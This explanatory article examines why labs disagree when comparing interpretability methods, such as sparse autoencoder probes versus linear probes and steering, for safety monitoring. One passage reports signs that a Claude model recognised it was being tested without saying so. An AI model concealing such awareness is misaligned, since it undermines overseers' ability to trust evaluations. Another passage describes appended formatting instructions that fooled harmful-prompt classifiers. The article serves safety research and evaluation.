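# Why labs reach conflicting conclusions from comparisons of the same safety methods

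## What does it mean to compare two safety methods?

AI safety research produces two broad kinds of method. Interpretability methods help researchers see what is happening inside a language model, for instance whether it is handling a request for help with a cyberattack. Alignment methods change how the model behaves, for instance so that it refuses the request. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and university groups work on both kinds, and they test each new method against a baseline, the simpler or established method it has to outperform. Groups that appear to make the same comparison often disagree about which method is better.

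A similar, older problem concerns explanations of single predictions. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools that explain a prediction by ranking the inputs behind it, such as the salary and credit score behind a refused loan. Of the 25, 21 had often seen two tools explain the same prediction differently. When labs reach conflicting conclusions, researchers disagree about which tool is better, and their answers also depend on every choice they made when they set up the test.

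### Activations and linear probes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of steps called layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's best-known chatbots, each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers passed on (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

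The position in the text matters as well as the layer. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". A typical language model uses only the text up to the current token, so its activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences. The activations can reflect whether the bar is a pub or a rod only at later tokens.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. To build one, researchers collect texts with labels (harmful or harmless, say), record the activations $h$ at one layer, and fit a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$:

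$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and the offset, and uses the function $\sigma$ to map the total to a number between 0 and 1. The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the text has the property. The language model does not change. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probes in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, had an error rate of 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last, so someone who tried the method only near the input would have thought it almost worthless.

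Google DeepMind now uses probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a probe judges a whole prompt, so it needs a rule for combining the tokens. It can average over them or use max-pooling, which keeps the highest value each unit reaches anywhere in the text. One harmful sentence in a long harmless document barely changes the average but can determine the maximum. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing kinds of probe trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. This is a case of distribution shift, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. Training on long prompts would have helped, but at more than ten times the training cost.

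The usual score for a classifier is the AUROC. A probe outputs a number for each prompt, and its user picks a threshold above which to flag a prompt. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. The AUROC covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts get 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful prompt has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation would give 1.0, and guessing would give 0.5.

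### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which finds only what its labels describe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to represent activations using a few active units from a very large set. Researchers want this because a single unit in the original model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They chose that layer partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

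An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a value for each unit $i$ from the activations $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a unit is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each unit has its own direction $d_i$, a list as long as $x$. The decoder scales each direction by the value of its unit, adds them all up, and adds a fixed list $b$. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

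$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active unit, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because otherwise training could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match.

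The units are called features, and ideally each stands for one recognisable concept. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million features, the strongest activations of one feature were almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. That feature also responded to the bridge's name in other languages and to pictures of it. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token. But about 65 percent of the features in that SAE never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues report only that the rebuilt activations captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. A method that works from the features alone has no access to whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.

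One such method is the SAE probe, a classifier trained on SAE features instead of raw activations, and labs dispute whether it improves on an ordinary linear probe. The term "SAE" covers several designs. Some drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the $k$ largest units, while others learn a separate threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues warn that benchmark rankings of these designs vary with the metric.

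### Steering and preference training

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it writes. The simplest version adds a direction $v$ to the activations at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The steering strength is $\alpha$. Too small a value has no effect, and too large a value makes the text incoherent. Researchers can get $v$ by averaging the activations on prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts that it answers. Adding $v$ then pushes the model towards refusal. They can also steer with an SAE feature by fixing its value and using the decoder to compute the new activations. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

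Preference training changes the model permanently. People or other models pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. For example, they might prefer an answer that admits doubt to one that invents a source.

### What "A beats B" claims

Every result in a comparison is a score, and the score depends on much more than the method:

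$$S = S(\text{method, base model, layer, data, search budget, metric, seed})$$

The base model is the language model researchers apply the method to. The data include both the training and test sets. The search budget is the number of settings, such as learning rates or steering strengths, that researchers try before reporting the best result. The metric turns behaviour into a number. The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and a different seed gives a somewhat different result. Some methods, such as preference training, have no layer to choose, but the rest of the list applies to every method.

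Let $c$ be one complete choice of everything except the method. A single experiment measures the difference $\Delta(c) = S(A, c) - S(B, c)$ at one $c$. "A beats B" is a broader claim that $\Delta$ is positive across some range of conditions. Authors often leave that range unstated, and they may not say whether A wins everywhere in it or only on average. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that SAE probes score below logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, on average across 113 datasets. SAE probes could still win on many of the individual datasets.

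Changing a single condition can change how well a method appears to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models researchers have deliberately given a known trait. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later ones for a trait labelled ItalianFood, but the later layers were better for a trait labelled MilitarySubmarine. A group that always steers at the middle layer would therefore overrate or underrate the method, depending on which trait it picked.

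The choice of metric can also lead to conflicting conclusions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares candidate circuits, which are sets of model parts meant to account for a behaviour. It keeps the circuits, prompts and interventions fixed and changes only the score for how faithful a circuit is to the model. Under each of three such scores, the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well scored higher in some pairs.

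The following table uses invented numbers to show the effect on two methods at once. A and B are classifiers for harmful prompts. The researchers test each at two layers and score it by AUROC and by the share of harmful prompts it catches when the threshold allows false alarms on 1 percent of harmless prompts.

| Method | AUROC, layer 10 | AUROC, layer 20 | Caught, layer 10 | Caught, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
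| A | 0.94 | 0.95 | 52% | 70% |
| B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 61% | 66% |

A has the higher AUROC at layer 10 and B has the higher AUROC at layer 20, but the order is reversed at both layers when the measure is share caught. The rankings can differ because AUROC covers every threshold, including lax ones that nobody would use in practice, while the share caught depends on a single strict one. Even two groups that both use AUROC and test both layers can disagree. If they average over the layers, A leads by 0.945 to 0.940, but if they use each method's best layer, B leads by 0.97 to 0.95. None of these groups has made a mistake, and each could truthfully write "our method beats the baseline" in its abstract. For a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day, the share caught is probably the better guide, since even a 1 percent false alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

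### Four sources of conflict

When two groups do publish opposite verdicts, it helps to ask which of four things has happened, because the remedies differ.

The groups may have asked different questions. A Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tested SAE probes under distribution shift and took the poor results as evidence against SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect SAE might not help such a probe, and that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. If he is right, the results may be sound, but the conclusion needs rewording, and more experiments of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

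Chance is one explanation to rule out early. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 percent of 400 test prompts. The standard error of that figure is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 400} = 0.015$, or 1.5 percentage points, so a rival's score of 91 percent is very weak evidence that the rival is better. Training adds more noise. Kramár and colleagues found that probes which differed only in their random starting point varied a good deal in performance, especially the more complex, non-linear ones, so they trained many and kept the best. If new seeds moved the scores in the invented table by 0.02, A's lead of 0.005 would not show that A is better. Larger test sets and repeated runs reduce this source of conflict, but they require more data and compute.

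A test can also be unfair or faulty. In the data that Smith and colleagues first assembled, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the team evened out the formatting before running its comparison. Unfairness is harder to establish than a fault like this. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that an earlier steering benchmark understated how well SAEs steer, in part because it applied a single steering strength to all features. With a strength chosen for each feature, and with features selected and named using labelled data, SAEs came close to a baseline that retrains a small part of the model but still did worse than plain prompting. But the SAEs did not have the help of labelled data in the original test, so some of the improvement may come from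 measuring something different, namely how well SAEs steer when someone has already found the right feature.

Finally, researchers can accept the same results but judge them by different standards of usefulness. Smith and colleagues wanted SAEs to beat baselines, or at least come close, on a task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, found that small decision trees built on SAE features classified prompts about biological weapons less accurately than the team's other classifiers did. The team still thought such a tree could be a good option where ease of understanding matters more than performance, since a person can see which concepts led it to flag a prompt. The choice between these standards depends on what the classifier is for and how much accuracy its users will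 give up to be able to understand it, so measuring accuracy further would not settle it.

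## Do sparse autoencoders make better classifiers than simple probes?

Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, six research teams compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire (which sells interpretability tools) found at least some advantage for SAEs. Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception) and a group led from MIT found that probes on raw activations generally did better.

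Nobody had much reason to expect an SAE to beat a simple probe on texts like the training texts, since its features lose some of the information in the activations. Researchers hoped SAEs would help under harder conditions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind team, explain why by sorting the patterns a probe can learn into three kinds. Noise holds only in the particular training examples, a spurious correlation holds throughout the source of those examples but nowhere else, and the true signal holds everywhere. More data removes noise but not spurious correlations. The brackets in DeepMind's early data were a spurious correlation, so a probe that detected them could do well on fresh prompts from the same collections and then fail on prompts from anywhere else.

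The team expected a classifier limited to a few recognisable concepts to be less able to use such shortcuts than a linear probe that weighs thousands of units. After the experiments they were less sure. An SAE can have a feature for the shortcut as easily as for the real concept, and harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts.

### Three results in favour of SAEs

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts, then tested on other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They used the middle layer of two models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. With max-pooling, SAE features matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic sets. The gap was clearest on prompts translated into languages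 such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 for features and 0.90 for raw activations. On the human-written prompts, raw activations from Sonnet did slightly better than features. The team called raw activations "a strong baseline".

OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, April 2025) compared classifiers built on GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat a linear probe on the last token, except on film reviews when training examples were scarce. A third method, prompted probing, adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, runs the model on the result and probes the last token. It needed the fewest labelled examples.

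Prompted probing requires an extra run of the model for every text, so Tillman and Mossing's advice depends on the developer's compute. They recommend prompted probing to anyone with enough compute for the extra runs. Otherwise, they suggest SAE probes if the developer has enough compute to train an SAE, and a plain linear probe if not. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute. Theirs had about 500,000 features and was trained on 136 billion tokens of text, followed by 7.7 billion tokens of chat.

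Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) makes the strongest claim for SAEs. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. Goodfire trained probes on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that ran alongside the agent. It used synthetic messages for training, for privacy reasons, and real ones for the final test. The main measure was recall, the share of personal details that a probe found, because Rakuten cared most about not missing any. SAE probes kept much more of their recall on real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

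### Three results against

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 to test the probes under distribution shift. The shifted prompts came from different collections and used different disguises: some were harmful requests reworded or framed to look acceptable, and others were innocent tasks involving alarming text. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the shifted ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with a handful of features, up to about 20, fitted it well, but their performance fell more than the linear probe's on the shifted prompts, contrary to the team's prediction.

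*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, led by Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels at MIT, covers far more tasks, from detecting spam to predicting whether a headline ran on a front page. Its main experiments use the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, the group trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, picked the one that scored best on validation data, and tested it on separate data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. This time they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average test score fell slightly, when it should have risen if SAE probes were a useful addition.

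The group also made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class much rarer than the other, and flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with a distribution shift, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

Apollo Research tried SAE probes for detecting deceptive behaviour, but Smith and colleagues report that its linear probes did better. The table lists the other five comparisons.

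| Organisation | Base model | Layer | Pooling for SAE probe | Raw-activation baseline | Test data | Result | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues | 18-layer model; Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | Max-pooling and last token | Linear probe | Bioweapons prompts, synthetic and human-written | 0.96 against 0.90 on translated and encoded text; raw slightly ahead on human-written prompts | Features can be competitive |
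| Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 20 | Max-pooling and fixed token | Linear probe | Harmful intent, with new sources and disguises | Linear probe 0.999; SAE probes lower | Give SAE research lower priority |
| MIT, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | Gemma 2 9B; core results repeated on Llama 3.1 8B | 20; 16 | Last token; max-pooling on a subset | Five methods; attention probe on a subset | 113 datasets | No average gain from adding SAE probes | No consistent advantage |
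| OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o | 75% of depth | Max-pooling and last token | Linear probe, last token | Harassment, violence, wrong answers, film reviews | SAE probes usually ahead; worse under shift in 2 of 4 cases | Use SAE probes if compute is limited when the monitor runs |
| Goodfire with Rakuten, Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | None, one label per token | Tree-based and attention probes | Personal data in real messages | SAE probes ahead on recall | SAE probes carry over better to real data |

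### Max-pooling and attention probes

The MIT group offers two explanations for Anthropic's more favourable result. The first is that Anthropic used one dataset, which could be among the few where SAE probes win. The group could not check this because it did not have access to the data. The second is that the SAE probes' advantage came from max-pooling.

Max pooling across tokens suits SAE features much better than raw activations. Suppose a layer has only two units and a probe adds them together. One token has the activations $(3, -3)$ and another has $(-3, 3)$, so each scores 0. Taking each unit's highest value across the two tokens gives $(3, 3)$, which scores 6. The text appears to contain the property strongly, although neither token does. An SAE feature avoids this problem because its value measures how strongly one direction is present at a token, so its highest value is the strongest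 appearance of that direction in the text.

According to the MIT paper, Anthropic's baseline pooled raw activations separately for each unit. The paper adds that such pooling works poorly, but the table it cites doesn't include pooled raw activations. Tillman and Mossing provide evidence for the claim from GPT-4o, where max-pooling substantially raised the scores of SAE probes but lowered those of raw probes.

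A better baseline would let a raw probe learn which tokens matter. The MIT group built one, called an attention probe, which computes

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_u \exp(x_u \cdot q)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and $v$ is a list of weights like those in an ordinary linear probe. The other learned list, $q$, sets each token's weight $a_t$, and these token weights add up to 1. If $q$ is all zeros, the probe averages over all tokens equally. If one token has a much larger $x_t \cdot q$ than the rest, the probe's output depends almost entirely on that token.

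Last-token SAE probes beat the raw baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. With max-pooling, they won on 19.6 percent. That fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers added attention probes to the raw baselines and let both sides choose between reading the last token and reading the whole text. These figures rest on few datasets. The paper describes a sample of 60, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

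On a hate speech dataset, the last-token raw probe scored 0.722, a max-pooled SAE probe 0.788 and the attention probe 0.812. A group that compared only the first two would have credited the SAE with a gain that came from using the whole text. But the attention probe did not always score highest. On a dataset about digestive diseases, it scored 0.655, compared with 0.686 for the SAE probe and 0.618 for the last-token probe.

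OpenAI's results fit the same explanation. Prompted probing uses raw activations, but the added question leads the model to gather the relevant information at the last token. With plenty of training data, it performed about as well as SAE probes, and combining the two methods brought no substantial gain. This would make sense if both methods mainly make up for the last-token probe's failure to use the rest of the text. The explanation also fits the film reviews, where max-pooling hurt performance. Tillman and Mossing suggest that most of the information about sentiment is already at the last token, so pooling mainly adds noise.

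DeepMind found that max-pooling performed only slightly better than probing a fixed token. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma concentrates information about harmful content at the token that ends the user's turn. If so, a linear probe would need only the activations at that token.

Max-pooling therefore probably explains much of the advantage Anthropic and OpenAI saw. Neither lab reports results for an attention probe on the same data, which would test this directly. Pooling cannot explain Goodfire's result, because its probes label each token separately rather than pooling across tokens, and its baselines on raw activations included attention probes.

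### How hard each team tuned the baseline

Tillman and Mossing tuned the raw probes and SAE probes to a similar degree. For raw probes, they tried several layers and strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small. For SAE probes, they tuned the regularisation together with the number of features. They also tried max-pooling and averaging raw activations across tokens, but both did worse than using only the last token. The comparison was therefore still uneven, because the SAE probe had an effective way to use the whole text and the unprompted raw probe did not.

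Goodfire let each method use its best classifier. For the SAE probe this was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. For the raw probe it was XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Goodfire also reports results for a raw probe with a random forest, so the two methods can be compared using the same classifier. It searched widely over settings and designs for the attention probes, and it gave extra weight to rare classes when training them but not the other probes. This weighting should usually raise recall on rare items such as phone numbers. Neglected baselines are therefore unlikely to explain Goodfire's result, although Goodfire doesn't report how many settings it tried for each method.

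The MIT group became less positive about SAE probes as it improved its baselines and its way of choosing methods. An earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels had been considerably more positive. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) describes how the promising results disappeared one after another. SAE probes seemed to win on some noisy datasets when the group compared each side's best test score, but not when it had to choose a method from validation scores, as a real user would. The two researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to win.

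The group used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average, so the final design still favoured raw activations. A reader of the post objected that some concepts may have a clear feature at another layer but none at layer 20. A linear probe can compensate by combining many weakly related directions, but an SAE probe limited to a few features has less to combine. One reply doubted that the layer would make a big difference but agreed that the choice somewhat favoured raw probes. However, the group also chose the SAEs and the number of features partly from average test scores, which gave SAE probes a slight advantage.

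### What the SAEs learned from

An SAE only learns features for things that were common enough in its training data. DeepMind's team first used SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's released collection, trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary text. The team suspected that these SAEs lacked features for conversations. Further training on chats closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chats gave similar results, as did adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data.

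Adding biology text to the training data for Anthropic's SAE improved the SAE probes' scores on every test set except the human-written one. But OpenAI trained its SAE without extra text related to its tasks, and its SAE probes still beat plain linear probes. Relevant training data therefore doesn't explain why SAE probes beat linear probes in some studies and lost to them in others.

Smith and colleagues also measured how much information their SAEs lost. They trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. On test prompts like those in training, using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by less than 0.003. Under distribution shift, where SAEs were supposed to help, it lowered AUROC by 0.048, or 0.039 for an SAE with chat training.

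In a related and stranger result from Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the leftover, the difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the raw activations. They suspect that the sparsity penalty makes features weaker than they should be, so some of each feature stays in the leftover. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding the leftover to them closed the gap.

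The number of features can refer to the size of the SAE, how many features are active at each token, or how many a classifier may use. The MIT group tested SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features, and size made almost no difference. Scores improved when more features were active at each token and when the classifier could use more of them. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier worked best with about 1,000 features, but 10 were enough for competitive results on harassment when there was plenty of training data.

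Goodfire suggests that its SAE carried over well because it was small. It had 32,768 features, eight times the number of units in the layer, while earlier work mostly used 32 times. Larger SAEs tend to split one concept into many narrow features, and a classifier with little training data may then pick features that are too narrow. The MIT results give this idea little support. The MIT group's SAEs ranged from about 5 to 290 times the number of units, and the smaller ones were barely better. But the group compared sizes only without a distribution shift, so Goodfire's idea remains untested under distribution shift, where it was meant to apply.

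### Labels, language and the size of the shift

Goodfire also points to differences in the task. It labelled single tokens, while DeepMind and MIT classified whole texts. An SAE computes its features one token at a time, so token labels may suit it better. None of the six teams changed only the kind of label, so nobody knows how much this matters.

Language might explain the disagreement, since Anthropic's largest gap was on translated and encoded prompts and Goodfire's data included Japanese. On test data similar to the training data, Goodfire's SAE probes were ahead on Japanese and on mixed text but not on English alone. This comparison between languages is only rough, because the Japanese test used a different version of the base model and a different SAE.

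Other studies found the reverse. When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, SAE probes transferred worse than raw probes. The MIT group found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the group translated the texts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The group had first suspected that SAE probes failed under distribution shift because they relied on irrelevant features, but removing the features that another AI model judged irrelevant helped only a little. That could not fix a feature like the "living room" one, which was relevant to the task but too narrow.

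These results are easier to reconcile if we separate tests that introduced a new language from tests that did not. Goodfire trained both its SAE and its probes on English and Japanese, so the languages stayed the same at test time, but the messages changed from synthetic to real. In the OpenAI and MIT tests, the probe was tested on a language absent from its training data. A feature that responds only in English would be useless in those tests but would do no harm in a classifier also trained on Japanese examples. Anthropic's result on translated prompts still does not fit this explanation, but it comes from one dataset and has no margins of error, so it is hard to say how much weight to give it.

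Goodfire's remaining explanation is that its distribution shift was larger than those in earlier studies. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the shifts on a common scale. DeepMind's linear probe already scored 0.999 on the shifted prompts, so even a perfect SAE probe could have improved on it by only 0.001. DeepMind's experiment is good evidence that its SAE probes lost information that mattered, but much weaker evidence about harder shifts, where linear probes do badly and an alternative might help. Goodfire's test could detect an improvement because its raw probes lost a good deal of recall on real messages. A useful next experiment would run both methods, with several SAEs, on tasks where linear probes fail.

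### SAEs as a way to find flaws in data

DeepMind's linear probe won on data that the team had cleaned with the help of SAEs. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this difference along with the brackets. Smith and colleagues say that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, because without this cleaning the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the shifted prompts.

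Bricken and colleagues used a flaw of this kind to attack their own classifiers. One of their SAE features responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, and the classifier treated it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They added each of three endings with such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, which made 900 test cases. Both the SAE probe and the raw probe classified almost all of these as harmless. When the team looked for endings by examining the raw probe instead, they missed the weakness they had found with the SAE and found only polite phrases of thanks, which fooled the classifiers far less often.

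A linear probe can sometimes reveal the same pattern in a dataset as an SAE. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE feature led Kantamneni and Engels's group at MIT to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The group then ran the linear probe over millions of tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. They still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because public tools already provide descriptions of its features. They also note that running a probe over other text reveals only the strongest pattern it relies on, while an SAE separates several.

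The same group found one case where a single feature was clearly the better classifier. They used a majority vote of three language models to check a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and judged about a quarter of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a feature that responded to bad grammar beat the linear probe by a wide margin. The probe had learned some of the label errors, which the feature could not copy because it was learned without labels.

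### How independent the results are

The two most detailed negative studies share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both rely mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. A weakness in those SAEs could affect both studies. The MIT group reduced this worry by repeating its core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another source. SAE probes again had no significant advantage.

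The favourable results are harder for outsiders to check because Rakuten's messages, Anthropic's prompts, and the activations of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet are all private. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability works in a product, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. But Goodfire published results that do not help its case, including the lack of an advantage on English. DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs and also had reason to hope they would do well. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason to want its result repeated on open data, though it is not evidence that the result is wrong.

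### What the labs did next

The labs disagreed partly because they had different standards for a good result. DeepMind's SAE probes performed nearly as well as its linear probe when they used five or more features, and in some cases the best single feature came close. DeepMind still counted this as a failure because the linear probe was simpler and performed better. Rakuten adopted SAE probes to detect personal details even though they did not beat every alternative. A smaller language model retrained for the task matched them when a detection had to cover a detail exactly, and outperformed them when covering half of it was enough.

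Rakuten's result would look marginal by DeepMind's standard. Goodfire's argument for SAE probes is partly practical. A company that already runs one model for monitoring can add new probes to it at almost no cost, whereas a retrained model needs more training for each new task. But this argument applies to raw probes too, and so does Goodfire's most striking comparison. Probing Llama gave an F1 score, a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent for asking the same model. The only reasons to choose an SAE in particular are the better recall on real messages and the possibility of inspecting the features.

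In March 2025, DeepMind lowered the priority of research on SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues write that their probing results alone would not have been enough for that decision. They also cite the MIT study and disappointing results elsewhere on removing dangerous knowledge from models and on steering, which the AxBench benchmark tests. They kept SAEs as one tool among others, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, describes a broader change at DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Its authors include people from each of the three studies that found against SAE probes.

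Anthropic continued to use learned features, though more to explain behaviour than to classify it. Its *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test using 129 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered correctly every time. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the effect to a feature linked to refusal, and suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93 percent. A linear probe could have detected the harmful statement but would not have shown how it changed the answer.

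By 2026 Anthropic also had a different tool for reading activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested without saying so. Kantamneni had led the MIT study, and their co-author Dan Mossing had co-written OpenAI's.

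In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of explaining models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents of unwanted behaviour that need investigating and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. One priority is monitoring models by reading their activations directly, which is the use Bricken and colleagues were testing SAE probes for two years earlier.

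## Why do tests of steering disagree about sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind's doubts about SAEs also rested on tests of steering. The most prominent, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Stanford University, compared SAEs with ten other ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Simply asking the model to do so scored about five times as high as steering with an SAE feature. Two later papers argue that SAEs steer much better when researchers choose the features more carefully. Both report higher scores, but they also changed the concepts, the scoring or both. Much of the conflict therefore comes from testing different things.

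### How AxBench scores a response

AxBench tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers to unrelated instructions. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with short descriptions, mostly written by small OpenAI models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in two chat models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE needs no further training, because each concept already has a feature. For methods that learn from examples, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones.

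Each test used ten everyday instructions and 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions served to pick the best strength for that concept, and the other five gave the score. GPT-4o mini acted as judge and rated every response 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept ($c$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($i$), and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

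$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is zero, the harmonic mean $H$ is zero. Suppose one response gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0 and another gets 1, 1 and 1. The first has the higher ordinary mean (1.33 versus 1), but the second has the higher harmonic mean (1 versus 0).

Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give examples of both kinds. They asked a model steered with a "China" feature what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and it wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. A model steered with a "Poster" feature wrote a concert review that praised the orchestra's "vibrant posters" and got 1 on all three. The two responses have the same ordinary mean, but their harmonic means are 0 and 1. Ranking them by harmonic mean makes sense if the aim is a usable product, because the Beijing guide doesn't help a user who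 asked about Montgomery. A researcher who wants to know what the feature stands for would probably learn more from the Beijing guide.

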